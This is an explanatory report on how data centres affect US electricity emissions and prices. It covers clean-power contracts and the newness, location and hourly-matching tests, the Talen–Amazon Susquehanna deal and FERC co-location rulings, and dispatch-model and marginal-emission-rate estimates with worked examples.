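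Existing plants do not always run at full output, but this rarely helps a buyer. A hydroelectric dam can save water for a better hour, but a contract with its owner does not give it more water. Extra demand does not always mean more fossil fuel, either. Over some years, lasting demand leads developers to build new plants, including some wind and solar. This lowers the 120 tonnes in the example whether or not the data centre has a clean contract.

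A cap on total emissions from power stations, such as the European Union's, is a more serious complication. If the cap binds, a gas plant that runs more for a data centre uses permits that another plant or factory would have used, so total emissions may hardly change whatever the data centre buys. The American results above don't apply directly to such a system.

### Newly built and additional

Supply is additional if it would not have existed without the buyer. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the buyer, so rule-makers use a substitute they can check. The usual proposal credits clean power only if the plant is nearby, is newly built, and generates in the same hour as the customer uses the power. The European Union adopted all three tests in February 2023 for hydrogen made with electricity, counting plants up to three years old as new. In the United States, the American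 Clean Power Association, an industry group, backed them along with the Sierra Club, the Environmental Defense Fund and other environmental organisations.

A newly built plant need not be additional. If a solar farm is built because panels are cheap and a state law requires renewable power, it would exist anyway, and a data centre that later contracts for its output adds no clean generation. An old plant can be additional if it would have closed without the buyer. Dunkle Werner and Levinson criticise some researchers for treating "new" and "additional" as synonyms. A study that assumes every new plant is additional will find that purchases from new plants cause no emissions, but that finding follows from the assumption.

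Their own calculation makes the opposite assumption, that the new plants are coming anyway. They took the clean plants that Cambium, a model from the US government's National Renewable Energy Laboratory, expects developers to have built in the previous two years. They then worked out how much carbon dioxide one more MWh of demand would cause in the hours and areas where those plants generate. If z is the marginal emission rate in area i and hour t, and q is the new clean output there, the figure is a weighted average:

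rate under the three tests = Σ (z × q) / Σ q, summed over all areas and hours

Suppose new plants generate 300 MWh in an area where extra demand causes 400 kg of emissions per MWh, and 100 MWh in an area where it causes 800 kg per MWh. The average is (300 × 400 + 100 × 800) / 400, or 500 kg per MWh. On average, then, a buyer whose power passes all three tests causes 500 kg per MWh but reports zero.

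Cambium has two marginal rates. The short-run marginal emission rate is the emissions caused by one more MWh when the set of power stations is fixed. The long-run rate allows for plants that developers build or close in response to lasting demand. The results, in kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent per MWh, are:

| Year | Short run, any demand | Short run, passing the tests | Long run, any demand | Long run, passing the tests |
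|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 774 | 775 (100%) | 491 | 467 (95%) |
| 2030 | 574 | 530 (92%) | 290 | 230 (80%) |
| 2040 | 331 | 273 (82%) | 141 | 98 (69%) |

Power that passes all three tests therefore causes between 69 and 100% of the emissions of power that passes none. The modest reductions occur because new wind and solar farms tend to generate where and when the marginal generator is a little cleaner. In Oregon and Washington, however, passing the tests raises the long-run figure for 2030 by 25%, although from a very low 47 kg.

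The tests have a much bigger effect on how much power qualifies. Of the 2,950 TWh of zero-carbon output in 2030, 337 TWh comes from plants less than about two years old. A buyer must also use electricity in the hours when those plants generate. The usable amount is 301 TWh if buyers need to run at full capacity for at least a quarter of the year, 107 TWh if they need three quarters, and 7.5 TWh if they need every hour. That last amount is about enough for 860 MW of constant load in the entire country. Data centres run more steadily than most customers, so the larger figures probably overstate how much of this power they could use. An earlier edition of the Berkeley report projected that data centres would add 45 to 95 TWh of demand between 2027 and 2028 alone.

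So the tests can work, but mostly by creating a shortage of credits, which the rest of the market lacks. Dunkle Werner and Levinson's range of 69 to 100% applies to a buyer whose power comes from plants that developers would have built anyway. Once other buyers have taken all the power from those plants, the next buyer has to get a new plant built, and the range no longer applies. They acknowledge that they do not model this response.

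Models that do include it can give very different results. Dunkle Werner and Levinson describe a 2023 simulation of the western United States by Ricks, Xu and Jenkins, who added clean demand about as large as all current industrial use. With hourly matching, the extra demand caused no emissions in California and the Pacific Northwest, but fossil plants met a large part of it elsewhere in the West. The two studies disagree less than it seems, because the other one added only a small amount of demand to a grid with spare clean power. For data centres, much depends on whether their demand for credits stays small compared with what developers would build anyway.

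That baseline is also out of date, because the projection assumes that the clean-energy tax credits in the 2022 Inflation Reduction Act stay in place, and Congress cut them short for new wind and solar farms in 2025. Fewer clean plants will now be built anyway, so the tests would start to make a difference sooner, and the marginal rates are probably too low. Dunkle Werner and Levinson also define "nearby" and "new" more strictly than most real schemes would, so the pool would be larger in practice than they estimate.

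### Amazon and the Susquehanna nuclear plant

Talen Energy owns most of Susquehanna, a two-reactor, 2,500 MW nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The plant feeds the PJM Interconnection grid, which covers 13 states and Washington, DC. In 2024 Talen announced the sale of a data-centre campus beside the plant to Amazon Web Services. The campus had a direct connection to the reactors, an arrangement called co-location, and a planned size of 960 MW, according to World Nuclear News' *New supply agreement expands Talen-Amazon partnership*. The existing approval covered 300 MW, and in November 2024 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) rejected an amendment that would have allowed more.

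Talen and Amazon replaced the plan in June 2025. Power Magazine's *Talen, Amazon Launch $18B Nuclear PPA* describes a 17-year contract for up to 1,920 MW, worth $18 billion. Under the new arrangement, the reactors send all their output to the grid, the local utility PPL delivers electricity to Amazon's sites, and Talen sells it to Amazon as a retail supplier. The companies planned to move the original 300 MW to this arrangement in spring 2026.

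The conclusion of the fungibility argument holds even when a direct wire makes the electricity traceable. If the nuclear plant in the invented grid is wired straight to the 300 MW data centre, the grid receives only 1,200 MW of clean power. The other customers still need 2,000 MW, so gas plants still have to supply 800 MW. They emit 320 tonnes of carbon dioxide an hour, the same as under the paper contract. Moving Amazon's 300 MW from the private connection to the grid should therefore make almost no difference to emissions.

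If Amazon drew the full 1,920 MW constantly, the contract would cover 16.8 TWh a year. Cambium's 2030 marginal emission rates for the eastern part of PJM are 336 kg per MWh in the long run and 663 kg in the short run. At those rates, Amazon's use would cause about 6 to 11 million tonnes of emissions a year, compared with zero when counted by contract. These figures are rough because marginal rates are meant for small changes and Amazon will take years to reach 1,920 MW, if it does.

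Talen and Amazon both describe the power as carbon-free, and a release reprinted in BIC Magazine's *Talen Energy expands nuclear energy relationship with Amazon* applies the term to both the plant and Amazon's supply. That is accurate about the reactors, but they were running before Amazon began buying their power. Talen would have a better case if the contract kept the plant open, but there is little sign that it was at risk of closing. Talen said the deal would reduce its reliance on federal tax credits for nuclear power, so it already had that support. The price that PJM pays generators to be available also rose from $28.92 to $269.92 per megawatt-day between the 2024/25 and 2025/26 delivery years, according to Wilson, Li and Grostefon (2026), in *FERC Greenlights PJM Co-Located Load Framework in Part*. For a plant that runs all the time, that increase is worth about $10 per MWh.

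The contract could lead to additional supply. American Nuclear Society's *Talen and Amazon expand their partnership for Pennsylvania* mentions plans to add new energy to the PJM grid and to explore building small reactors in Pennsylvania. Output from any plants built because of Amazon would count as additional, but so far these are only plans.

Environmental groups came to support the three tests largely through the fight over hydrogen subsidies, but the tests are easy to apply here. Susquehanna is nearby and generates in nearly every hour, but it dates from the 1980s, so it fails the newness test by decades. For buyers who need full power three quarters of the time, the projection shows 8.7 TWh of qualifying output in all of eastern PJM in 2030, about half of what the Susquehanna contract could cover. If Amazon had to find power that passed all three tests, it would have to get new plants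 built for the rest.

The utilities Exelon and American Electric Power, which own transmission lines in the region, opposed the 2024 amendment for a different reason. They argued that a data centre beside a power plant still relies on the grid and should pay for it. When a reactor shuts down for refuelling, for instance, the data centre will need electricity from elsewhere.

### What the regulator has ruled

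FERC has mostly dealt with the utilities' complaint. In February 2025 it ordered PJM to justify its rules on co-location, and in December 2025 it found them unreasonable because they were unclear, transmission owners applied them inconsistently, and co-located customers could benefit from the grid without paying. FERC told PJM to make these customers choose a type of transmission service. They can take full network service, with an interim version while the necessary upgrades are under way, reserve a fixed amount of firm grid use for at least a year, or accept a cheaper service that PJM may interrupt.

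Exelon and another utility group, FirstEnergy, asked for a rehearing of the December order, while Earthjustice, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Sierra Club asked for a limited clarification. FERC's *Order on Rehearing, Clarification, Compliance Filing, and Paper Hearing* (June 2026) records these requests and largely keeps the new system. PJM had wanted to offer the interruptible service only while the co-located generator was out of action, but FERC said it must be available every day when the lines have room. A customer that twice ignores an instruction to cut its use will lose its service agreement. PJM proposed to start in June 2029, and FERC asked it to justify the delay and consider starting parts of the system sooner.

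These rulings would apply equally to a coal plant, since they set a price for relying on the grid regardless of whether the power is clean or the plant is new. They may still affect how often companies take over the output of existing reactors. If a private wire let a data centre avoid transmission charges, its owner had a financial reason to build beside an old plant, apart from the carbon claim. Charging for grid use weakens that reason.

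A separate PJM plan came closer to requiring new supply, with "bring your own new capacity" rules and a provision that would have let PJM cut off large customers that had no new generation to match their demand. FERC rejected most of it on 9 October 2026, saying that the curtailment provision intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). The plan was meant to ensure enough generating capacity, and a new gas plant would presumably have satisfied it, so it would not have required the new supply to be clean. On 16 November the main grid operators filed another round of proposals with FERC. PJM's would study requests from large customers and new generators in a single one-year review, and other operators' filings again include rules on customers bringing their own capacity (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators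 file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

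## Which power stations run more in the first years, and what does that do to prices and emissions?

Whatever contracts a data centre signs, most of its electricity in the first few years comes from existing power stations, because new ones take longer to connect. Kay and colleagues put the wait to connect a new plant to the American grid at more than five years. Nuclear, wind and solar plants already run whenever they can, so the extra output comes mainly from coal and gas plants. The emissions depend on how often each fuel supplies the extra power, and the effect on prices depends on how much more the next plant costs to run than those already running.

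### Estimating the short-run marginal emission rate

Large American power stations report their hourly emissions, but nobody can observe which of them responded to a particular customer's demand. Researchers have to estimate the short-run marginal emission rate, either from past data or with a model of how grid operators choose which plants to run.

Those who use past data fit a regression to hourly records:

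change in emissions = β × change in demand + effects of weather, fuel prices and so on + error

The fitted β is the marginal emissions rate. Suppose demand changes by +200, −100 and +300 MWh in three successive hours, and emissions change by +110, −45 and +150 tonnes. Ignoring the other terms, the best-fitting β is the sum of the products (71,500) divided by the sum of the squared demand changes (140,000), or 0.51 tonnes per MWh. Real studies use thousands of hours. The method needs no theory of how operators run the grid, but it measures the response to ordinary swings in demand, such as people coming home in the evening. A data centre adds a constant load day and night, so different plants may supply it.

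A dispatch model simulates the merit order by choosing the cheapest set of plants that meets demand, based on each plant's running cost. Researchers run it again with more demand, then divide the change in emissions by the change in demand to get the marginal emissions rate. This works for a load of any size, but its accuracy depends on the assumptions about costs, breakdowns and power lines.

Both methods can show the marginal emissions rate rising while the average rate falls. *Why marginal CO2 emissions are not decreasing for US electricity* (Holland, Kotchen and colleagues, 2022) used regressions to track both rates over the decade to 2019. The average rate fell by 28%, but the marginal rate rose by 7%, mainly because coal plants were meeting more of the changes in demand.

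A grid's average emissions rate can fall while its marginal rate rises. In a hypothetical grid, coal plants emit 0.9 tonnes per MWh and gas plants 0.4. Over a decade, the mix changes from 50% coal, 40% gas and 10% wind to 30% coal, 40% gas and 30% wind, which cuts the average rate from 0.61 to 0.43 tonnes. Gas also becomes cheaper, so gas plants move ahead of some coal plants in the merit order. Coal is then marginal 50% of the time instead of 40%, with gas marginal the rest of the time, and the marginal rate rises from 0.60 to 0.65 tonnes. The new wind farms cut the average but not the marginal rate, unless some of their output was going to waste and could meet extra demand.

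Marginal and average emission rates were still far apart in 2025. *One number per hour is not enough* (Shi and Yan, 2026) models the dispatch of the 682 fossil-fuel units in PJM, the grid that serves northern Virginia's data centres. In the model, a 100 MW load caused emissions of 0.65 tonnes per MWh in January and 0.69 in July, while the regional average was 0.35 and 0.36. Over the twelve months, a company reporting at the average rate would have declared 47 to 59% less than its load caused, and the rest would have been spread across other customers' reported emissions.

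Those percentages are probably too high. Every five minutes, PJM publishes a locational marginal emission rate, which is the change in the whole system's emissions when demand rises slightly at one point on the network. At Ashburn, in the middle of the Virginia cluster, the rate was typical of coal in 21% of intervals in January and 28% in July. The dispatch model, which does not include power lines, puts coal at the margin in 45 to 49% of hours. Assuming 0.38 tonnes per MWh for the gas intervals, 0.6 for the intermediate ones, 0.9 for coal and zero for the few negative ones gives a marginal rate of roughly 0.50 tonnes per MWh in January and 0.56 in July. By this crude estimate, a company using the average rate would miss about a third of the emissions it causes.

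### The Dallas Fed model

The most detailed estimate of how data centres have already affected the US grid comes from the Dallas Fed working paper. For each fuel-burning unit above 25 MW, Kay and colleagues calculated a running cost from the fuel it burns per MWh, the price of that fuel, its other operating costs and any pollution permits. They set each unit's capacity close to its highest recorded output and switched units off at random to mimic breakdowns. For every hour from 2021 to September 2025, the model finds the cheapest way for a region's units to match their actual combined output. It then removes the data centres' estimated load and solves the hour again.

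The weak point is that load. A commercial tracker lists the data centres, but a third of the entries give no power capacity and none gives actual use. Kay and colleagues filled in the missing capacities from each site's age and size and tried four assumptions about use:

| Scenario | Assumed use of data-centre capacity |
|---|---|
| High | Full power in every hour |
| Mid-range, steady | Typical industry use, spread evenly over the day |
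| Mid-range, peak | The same energy, concentrated in working hours around 1 pm |
| Low | Half the power of the mid-range case |

The correlation between the model's simulated generation and actual generation is 0.86 for individual units over a year but only 0.63 hour by hour, so its annual results are more reliable than its results for any single evening.

In the mid-range cases, data centres raised the cost of running the fuel-burning fleet by about 5% in 2021 and 10% by the spring of 2025. The effect was several percentage points larger in spring and autumn than in summer and winter, because plant owners schedule maintenance for the mild months. With fewer units available, operators have to turn to the expensive ones sooner when demand rises.

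Kay and colleagues' price estimate has changed between versions of their paper. In drafts from March and April 2026, data centres raised US wholesale prices by 2 to 6%, or by 3 to 5% in one version of the abstract. In dollars, the estimated rise was $0.50 to $2.00 per MWh by late 2025. The October revision puts the rise at 6.9% nationally by 2025. It models 23 regional markets that trade over lines of limited capacity, whereas the spring drafts modelled 22 regions with trade fixed at historical levels. By the formula for the price rise, a 6.9% increase from a load of about 5% of demand implies a supply elasticity of around 0.7, slightly below the range implied by the spring figures.

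The regional figures changed much more than the national ones. The percentages below for October 2024 and October 2025 come from Info Data's *Data center, negli Stati Uniti l’effetto sui prezzi dell’elettricità arriva al 15,4%* (2026).

| Region | April draft, mid-range | October revision |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia (with the Carolinas in the April draft) | about $5 per MWh, over 10% | 15.0% |
| Pacific Northwest | about $4 per MWh | 15.4% |
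| Texas | under $1 per MWh | 12.6% |
| California | under $0.75 even at full power | 8.6% |
| New England | – | 2.4% |
| Florida | – | 1.0% |

The estimated price effect in Texas at least tripled between the April and October versions, reaching $3 to $4 per MWh at a wholesale price of about $30. In April, Kay and colleagues explained the tiny effect by how quickly developers there build new supply. Trade is unlikely to explain the increase, because the Texas grid has only small connections to its neighbours. Some other assumption must have changed too, perhaps about how much data-centre load Texas has or how hard it runs. The ranking of regions is therefore less settled than the finding, in both versions, that northern Virginia and the Northwest are near the top. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (2026), which models the Texas grid separately,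 also finds that wholesale prices matter more there than the cost of reinforcing the network.

### Who receives the higher payments

A higher wholesale price applies to every MWh sold, including power that other customers were already buying. Suppose a market sells 1,000 MWh at $40 per MWh. A data centre takes another 100 MWh, and the price rises to $44 as more expensive plants switch on.

- Buyers now pay $48,400 instead of $40,000, an increase of $8,400.
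- Generating the extra 100 MWh costs about $4,200.
- The other $4,200 is extra profit for generators, and $4,000 of it comes from existing customers who pay $4 more for each of the same 1,000 MWh.

In this example, other buyers use as much electricity as before, but the data centre makes them pay more for it, and the extra money goes to the owners of existing plants.

In the April draft's mid-range peak scenario, Kay and colleagues found that data centres raised payments to fuel-burning generators by $34.4 billion between 2021 and September 2025. Of that, $21.8 billion covered extra production costs and $12.6 billion, or 37%, was profit. The October revision puts the profit share at roughly half. About $7.0 billion of the $12.6 billion arose in regions with regulated monopolies, where nobody directly pays the price the model calculates and regulators should in time pass the gain back to customers,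 whereas generators in competitive markets keep it. The gain in competitive markets was probably larger than the remaining $5.6 billion, because that figure leaves out nuclear, wind and solar plants, which receive the same higher price.

### Coal, gas and carbon dioxide

In the model, the extra load caused between 5 and 16 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions a month by 2025, depending on the scenario, a figure that had grown steadily since 2021. Kay and colleagues value the damage from emissions at $51 a tonne, which puts the total at $3 billion to $9.7 billion a year.

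The Berkeley laboratory's estimate of 234 TWh of data-centre electricity use in 2025 works out to 19.5 TWh a month. If each MWh caused 0.5 to 0.7 tonnes of emissions, about what the two sets of PJM figures suggest, data centres caused roughly 10 to 14 million tonnes a month, in the upper half of the Dallas range. The low scenario's 5 million tonnes would require data centres to use about half of the Berkeley estimate or less, which is hard to reconcile with the shipment records.

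The fuel used for extra generation varies by place. In New England and California it was almost all gas, while coal supplied a large part of it in much of the upper Midwest. In PJM, Shi and Yan found that coal would supply 44 to 47% of a sudden extra 1,000 MW in winter, and efficient gas plants about half. In July, more would come from older and simpler gas units, which burn more fuel per MWh. The same server can therefore cause more than twice as much carbon dioxide in a place or hour where coal supplies the extra power as in one where an efficient gas plant does.

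### What the model holds fixed

The spring drafts held trade between regions fixed, which exaggerates the local price effect of data centres in a region that imports power and understates it in one that exports. It also understates the increase in total generation costs, because without data centres the regions would have rearranged their trade to save money, which the model rules out.

To see how much this mattered, Kay and colleagues merged neighbouring regions and let power flow freely between them. The price effect shrank a great deal in Virginia and the Carolinas, and the national average effect fell too. But prices rose more than before in some places, because their cheap idle plants now ran to serve other regions. The October version includes limited trade in the model, which spreads price increases to regions with few data centres. Merging regions lowered the national effect, so trade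 alone probably did not raise the estimate to 6.9%.

The model also uses the same power stations with and without data centres. If some owners built a plant or kept one open because of data centres, the scenario without them should have fewer plants and higher prices, so the estimated price effect is too large. For the years to 2025 this error is probably small, since most plants that opened then were in development before anyone forecast this much demand. The direction of the error in emissions is uncertain, because the model overstates the emissions data centres add if they led to a new wind farm and understates them if they kept an old coal plant open.

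Several smaller assumptions bias the model's results in different directions. The model holds wind, solar, hydro and nuclear output fixed, so a data centre cannot use power that would otherwise be wasted, which overstates its emissions in windy places. It also assumes that other customers never cut back when prices rise, which overstates the price effect. However, it assumes that generators always offer their power at cost, which could understate the price effect because owners with few competitors may ask for more when supply is tight.

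Plants in the model can also start, stop and change output instantly, which real ones cannot. *Hidden Economic Consequences of Adapting to Fast Ramping Datacenter Loads* (2026) compares simulations that treat each hour separately with simulations that limit how much plants can change output from one hour to the next. With the limits, quickly changing data-centre load brought more expensive plants into use, because the slower units could supply only the steady part of demand. In one area, output from the most expensive unit doubled. In another area with a weak local grid, the simulations with limits found no solution for any of the 100 cases, so the comparison covers only places where the grid could handle the load.

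The 6.9% looks reasonable for the country as a whole. The emissions figure per MWh may be a little high, because a merit order that leaves out the power lines within each region seems to put coal at the margin too often, as it did in PJM.

### Projections to 2028

For 2026 to 2028, Kay and colleagues combined official forecasts of other demand with announced power-station openings and closures, then added planned data centres. In the mid-range cases they cut announced data-centre capacity by 40%, to allow for projects that fail or generate their own power. These are the April results for 2028:

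| | Rise in generation costs | Rise in wholesale price | Extra CO2 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| High: everything opens and runs flat out | about 60% | about 50% | 45–50 million tonnes |
| Mid-range | 20–30% | about 20% | over 20 million tonnes |
| Low | 10–15% | close to $10 per MWh in some months | – |

The high case is a stress test in which generation falls short of demand in a significant number of hours, so its prices are those of a grid in shortage. The revision by Kay and colleagues raises the estimate for 2025 to 6.9% but lowers the central estimate for 2028 to 12.3%. That is still a fast rise for three years, but it is far below the "50%" in the April abstract.

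In the April draft, Kay and colleagues tested how their result depended on supply. With no new wind farms and only a quarter or a half of the planned solar, the same data centres raised costs considerably more, because the smaller fleet had to run more expensive plants. This case has become more relevant since Congress cut short the tax credits for new wind and solar. When they assumed that developers had built a quarter of all new plants because of data centres, the price effect hardly changed until late 2028, when the main result was about 10% too high. The effect on emissions shrank from 2027, since much of the new supply is clean or efficient. Keeping open all the coal plants due to close lowered prices markedly in a few regions, including upstate New York and the upper Midwest, and raised emissions. Owners' decisions to build or keep plants matter mainly in the long run, and their effects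 are only beginning to show by 2028.

### Using AI model releases as a natural experiment

Dispatch models simulate how the grid responds to a new data centre rather than measuring it. Golden, Balasubramanian and Balasubramanian (2026), in *Certificates without Electrons*, tried to measure the response from grid data. They treated the release of large language models, such as GPT-3 and Llama 2, as sudden increases in electricity demand. They compared places near each developer's data centres with similar places elsewhere, before and after each release. This difference-in-differences design attributes to AI any change near the data centres that did not also occur in the comparison areas.

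They found that fossil plants near the data centres generated hundreds of GWh more (a GWh is 1,000 MWh), that local power quality worsened, and that wholesale prices rose by up to 25% in the most affected PJM zone while the model was active. The effects were larger for larger models. Power quality improved at data centres with their own generators, as one would expect if those generators absorbed the sudden changes in demand.

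This identifies the effect of AI only if release dates mark a jump in electricity use at known places, which is doubtful. A company trains a model for weeks or months before releasing it, and Golden and colleagues acknowledge that training dates and sites are generally unobserved. They found verified training information for four models, and for more than half of the models in the sample they confirmed when outside programmers could first use them. Even a correct date may not mark a jump. If a company's servers are already busy before a release, the new model replaces older work and the building draws about the same power. Consumption rises when new servers switch on, which can happen months before or after the release.

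Golden and colleagues tested whether the two groups of places were on similar paths before each release, and repeated the analysis with random dates and random locations. These checks make it unlikely that the results are pure chance. They don't rule out that the results reflect other companies building quickly in the same places and years as AI developers, because a random location elsewhere would not share that growth.

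The sizes of the effects are also hard to believe. In the October version of the Dallas model, all the country's data centres together raised northern Virginia's prices by 15%. The release of one model, adding a fraction of that load, could raise prices by 25% in a few congested weeks, but not typically. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson et al., 2021) estimated that training GPT-3 took 1,287 MWh, or about 1.3 GWh. The study's generation figure, in the hundreds of GWh, is more than a hundred times that, and the public could hardly have used the model much in its first months. The study's results are better read as a sign that prices and fossil generation rose around AI companies' sites than as the effect of a particular model.

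*Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026) uses a shift-share design, which predicts where data centres will grow from places' existing characteristics and the industry's wider growth. It finds that employment and house prices rise, and that electricity prices also rise, but only later. The delay is consistent with data centres gradually using up spare generation and grid capacity, and fits poorly with a price jump in the weeks after a model launch.

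### Large ramps and small ones

Marginal emission rates apply to small changes in demand, but a data-centre campus can change its load by hundreds of megawatts at once. On 22 July 2026, a fault on a transmission line in northern Virginia moved about 3,800 MW of data-centre load onto backup supplies, the largest such event in PJM's history. A change of that size changes the output of several power stations, each with its own emission rate.

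Shi and Yan therefore calculated what they call the directional carbon intensity. If E(L) is the system's emissions in a given hour when the campus draws L megawatts, a ramp of size Δ has these two rates:

upward rate = [E(L + Δ) − E(L)] / Δ

downward rate = [E(L) − E(L − Δ)] / Δ

For a very small change in demand, the emissions added or avoided per MWh normally equal the ordinary marginal rate. For a larger change, the rates for increases and decreases can differ from it and from each other. At 9 am on 20 January 2025, the marginal unit in the PJM model was a coal unit emitting 0.96 tonnes per MWh, with 47.5 MW of spare capacity. A 100 MW increase in demand would use up that capacity and draw the other 52.5 MW from an efficient gas unit emitting 0.40 tonnes per MWh, so each extra MWh would cause about 0.66 tonnes on average. The ordinary marginal rate overstates this by 45%. A 100 MW decrease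 would only turn down the coal unit, so each MWh saved would avoid 0.96 tonnes.

Errors of this kind are common for big changes. With a 100 MW ramp, the ordinary rate was off by more than 10% in 15 to 21% of hours in each month of 2025. With a 1,000 MW ramp, it was off by that much in 60 to 83% of hours, except in July, when the share was 42%. July's share was lower only because the units that responded happened to have similar emission rates. Adding realistic limits on how fast plants can respond made the errors more frequent.

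Over a month, though, the errors mostly cancel. Average upward and downward rates differed by no more than 0.025 tonnes per MWh in any month. Shi and Yan also describe a test in which other researchers added a 200 MW load to a model of the western US grid at 1,000 random places and hours. Total emissions rose 14% more than the ordinary marginal rates predicted. So for a data centre that runs steadily all year, an estimate based on a single marginal rate may be wrong by perhaps a tenth, while an operator who shifts computing between hours to cut emissions may often pick the wrong hour.

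PJM's published rates are also hard for such operators to follow because they change quickly. At Ashburn, consecutive five-minute intervals fell in the same category (coal, gas, intermediate or negative) less than half the time, so by the time a campus has responded, a different plant is probably marginal.

### The dispute over the marginal plant

Electricity Maps, a Danish company that sells data on the carbon intensity of electricity grids, argues that a single marginal plant may not exist. It has a commercial interest in the question. Its main product is an average rate, calculated from the mix of plants supplying each area, and customers would have less reason to buy it if they decided that only marginal rates matter. Organisations that supply marginal rates, such as the American non-profit WattTime, have the opposite interest.

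When power lines are full, one more MWh of demand usually raises output at some plants and lowers it at others. Take a triangle of three identical lines, with a coal plant at corner A, a gas plant at corner B and a data centre at corner C. Electricity spreads over every available route, so two thirds of each plant's output travels straight to C and one third goes round through the other plant's corner. If the line from A to C is already full, the only way to deliver one more MWh to C without overloading that line is for the gas plant to generate 2 MWh more and the coal plant 1 MWh less. If gas emits 0.4 tonnes per MWh and coal 0.9, emissions fall by 0.1 tonnes. Shi and Yan found negative marginal emission rates, meaning that extra demand lowered emissions, in nearly 5% of the intervals at Ashburn. They attribute these and the intermediate rates to congestion and to plants sharing the response.

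But a marginal emission rate is the change in the whole system's emissions per extra MWh, so it does not require a single marginal plant. In the triangle, two plants respond and the rate is −0.1 tonnes per MWh. The Dallas model does not rely on one marginal plant either, since it compares total emissions with and without the entire data-centre load.

The more serious difficulty is that marginal rates are much harder to verify. An average rate comes from recorded generation, while a marginal rate depends on an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. Average rates also add up to the total emitted. If every customer in PJM reported at the marginal rate from Shi and Yan's model, their accounts would add up to nearly twice what the power stations emitted. But average rates are a poor guide to decisions. In a test-system study that Shi and Yan cite, shifting data-centre work to places with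 low marginal rates was the only strategy that cut total emissions. Shifting it according to average rates left the total about the same or slightly higher, and moved about 1% of the reported emissions onto other customers.

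## Which power stations are built or kept open in the longer run?

A data centre may run for twenty years or more, long enough for developers to build power stations because of it and for owners to keep open old ones they had planned to close. Estimates that assume a fixed set of power stations leave out both effects.

An owner keeps a plant open if it earns enough above its running costs to pay for staff, repairs and other costs that don't depend on output. Suppose an old coal plant runs for 5,000 hours a year and sells each MWh for $8 more than the fuel and other running costs. That brings in $40,000 a year for each MW of capacity. If the fixed costs are $50,000 per MW, the owner will close it. A lasting $3 rise in the wholesale price raises that to $55,000, and the plant stays open. Developers of new plants make the same calculation but include construction costs. Where a regulated monopoly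 supplies the power, the utility decides what to build or close in a long-term plan that state regulators review, and its demand forecast matters more than the wholesale price.

Gagnon and Cole (2022), in *Planning for the evolution of the electric grid*, suggest that a change in demand lasting five years or more is probably enough to affect which power stations are built or kept open in most of the United States, because most planning cycles are about that long. They knew of no research on the question.

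### The long-run marginal emission rate

The long-run marginal emission rate counts the effect of one more MWh both on how existing plants run and on which plants exist. Gagnon and Cole calculated it with ReEDS, a model from the National Renewable Energy Laboratory that projects which power stations the US will build and close. They ran the model once as a baseline, then again with 5% more demand in every hour from 2024 onwards. The rate is the difference in emissions divided by the difference in demand, added up over 20 years:

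long-run rate = Σ [(E₁ − E₀) / (1 + d)ᵗ] ÷ Σ [(L₁ − L₀) / (1 + d)ᵗ]

E is emissions and L is demand in year t, with subscript 1 for the run with extra demand and 0 for the baseline. The discount rate d, set at 3%, gives later years less weight.

For a load spread across all hours, which is close to how a data centre runs, the long-run rate was 392 kg per MWh, compared with a short-run rate of 756 kg. Most of the difference comes from new wind and solar farms that the model added in response to the extra demand, which a short-run rate cannot include.

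The long-run emissions rate can be lower or higher than the short-run rate. In the hypothetical grid below, a 100 MW data centre connects, and gas plants emitting 0.4 tonnes per MWh meet the extra demand at first. A developer may respond by building a solar farm that averages 60 MW over the year, or the owner of a 150 MW coal plant that was about to close may keep it open. The coal plant emits 0.9 tonnes per MWh and costs less to run than the gas plants, so it runs at full output.

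| | Coal (MW) | Gas (MW) | Solar (MW) | Extra emissions (tonnes an hour) | Tonnes per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same plants as before | 0 | +100 | 0 | 40 | 0.40 |
| New solar farm | 0 | +40 | +60 | 16 | 0.16 |
| Coal plant stays open | +150 | −50 | 0 | 115 | 1.15 |

In the last row, each MWh the data centre uses causes more carbon dioxide than a coal plant emits in generating one, because the coal plant that stays open produces more than the data centre needs and the surplus displaces cleaner gas generation. Whether emissions per MWh are higher or lower in the long run than in the short run therefore depends on which investment decision the new demand changes.

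New plants also take time to arrive. Gagnon and O’Shaughnessy (2024), in *Consequential Analysis of the Greenhouse Gas Emissions Impacts*, a paper that Amazon funded and over which the laboratory kept editorial control, recommend a weighted average of the two rates:

rate = w × short-run rate + (1 − w) × long-run rate

Here w is the share of the data centre's life that passes before the grid adapts. If the solar farm takes three years to open and the data centre runs for 20, w is 0.15 and the rate is 0.15 × 0.40 + 0.85 × 0.16, or about 0.20 tonnes per MWh. They know of no research on what w should be.

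### Build margin and operating margin

Few countries have long-run rates from a model. An older method, from the accounting rules known as the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, needs much less data. The operating margin is the emission rate of the plants that simply run more or less because of the new demand. The build margin is the emission rate of the plants that open, close or change size because of it. The combined rate is a weighted average:

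rate = operating margin × (1 − w) + build margin × w

In Gagnon and O'Shaughnessy's worked case, existing fossil plants emit 400 kg per MWh, new plants emit nothing, and each group supplies half the extra generation, so the rate is 200 kg per MWh. In the solar row above, w is 0.6 and the formula correctly gives 0.16 tonnes per MWh.

The result depends heavily on w, and the usual values are rules of thumb. Guidance from the UN climate convention sets w at 66% for any increase in demand, which would cut the 200 kg to 136 kg. In model runs by Gagnon and Cole, the implied w ranged from almost 0 to almost 1, and was higher when the new load followed the output of wind and solar farms more closely. The coal row does not fit the formula, because the plant that stays open generates more than the entire new load, and w would have to be 1.5.

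### Why long-run estimates are hard to check

Researchers can test a short-run estimate against hourly records of what power stations did. A long-run estimate is harder to test because, for a load that starts today, it concerns plants that may open in 2035, compared with a future in which the load never existed. WattTime's *Extending our view to long-run marginal emissions* (2024) raises the problem of verifying a 20-year prediction without waiting 20 years. WattTime has an interest in promoting short-run rates, but Gagnon and O'Shaughnessy largely agree, writing that models of this type have not, as a class, been empirically validated.

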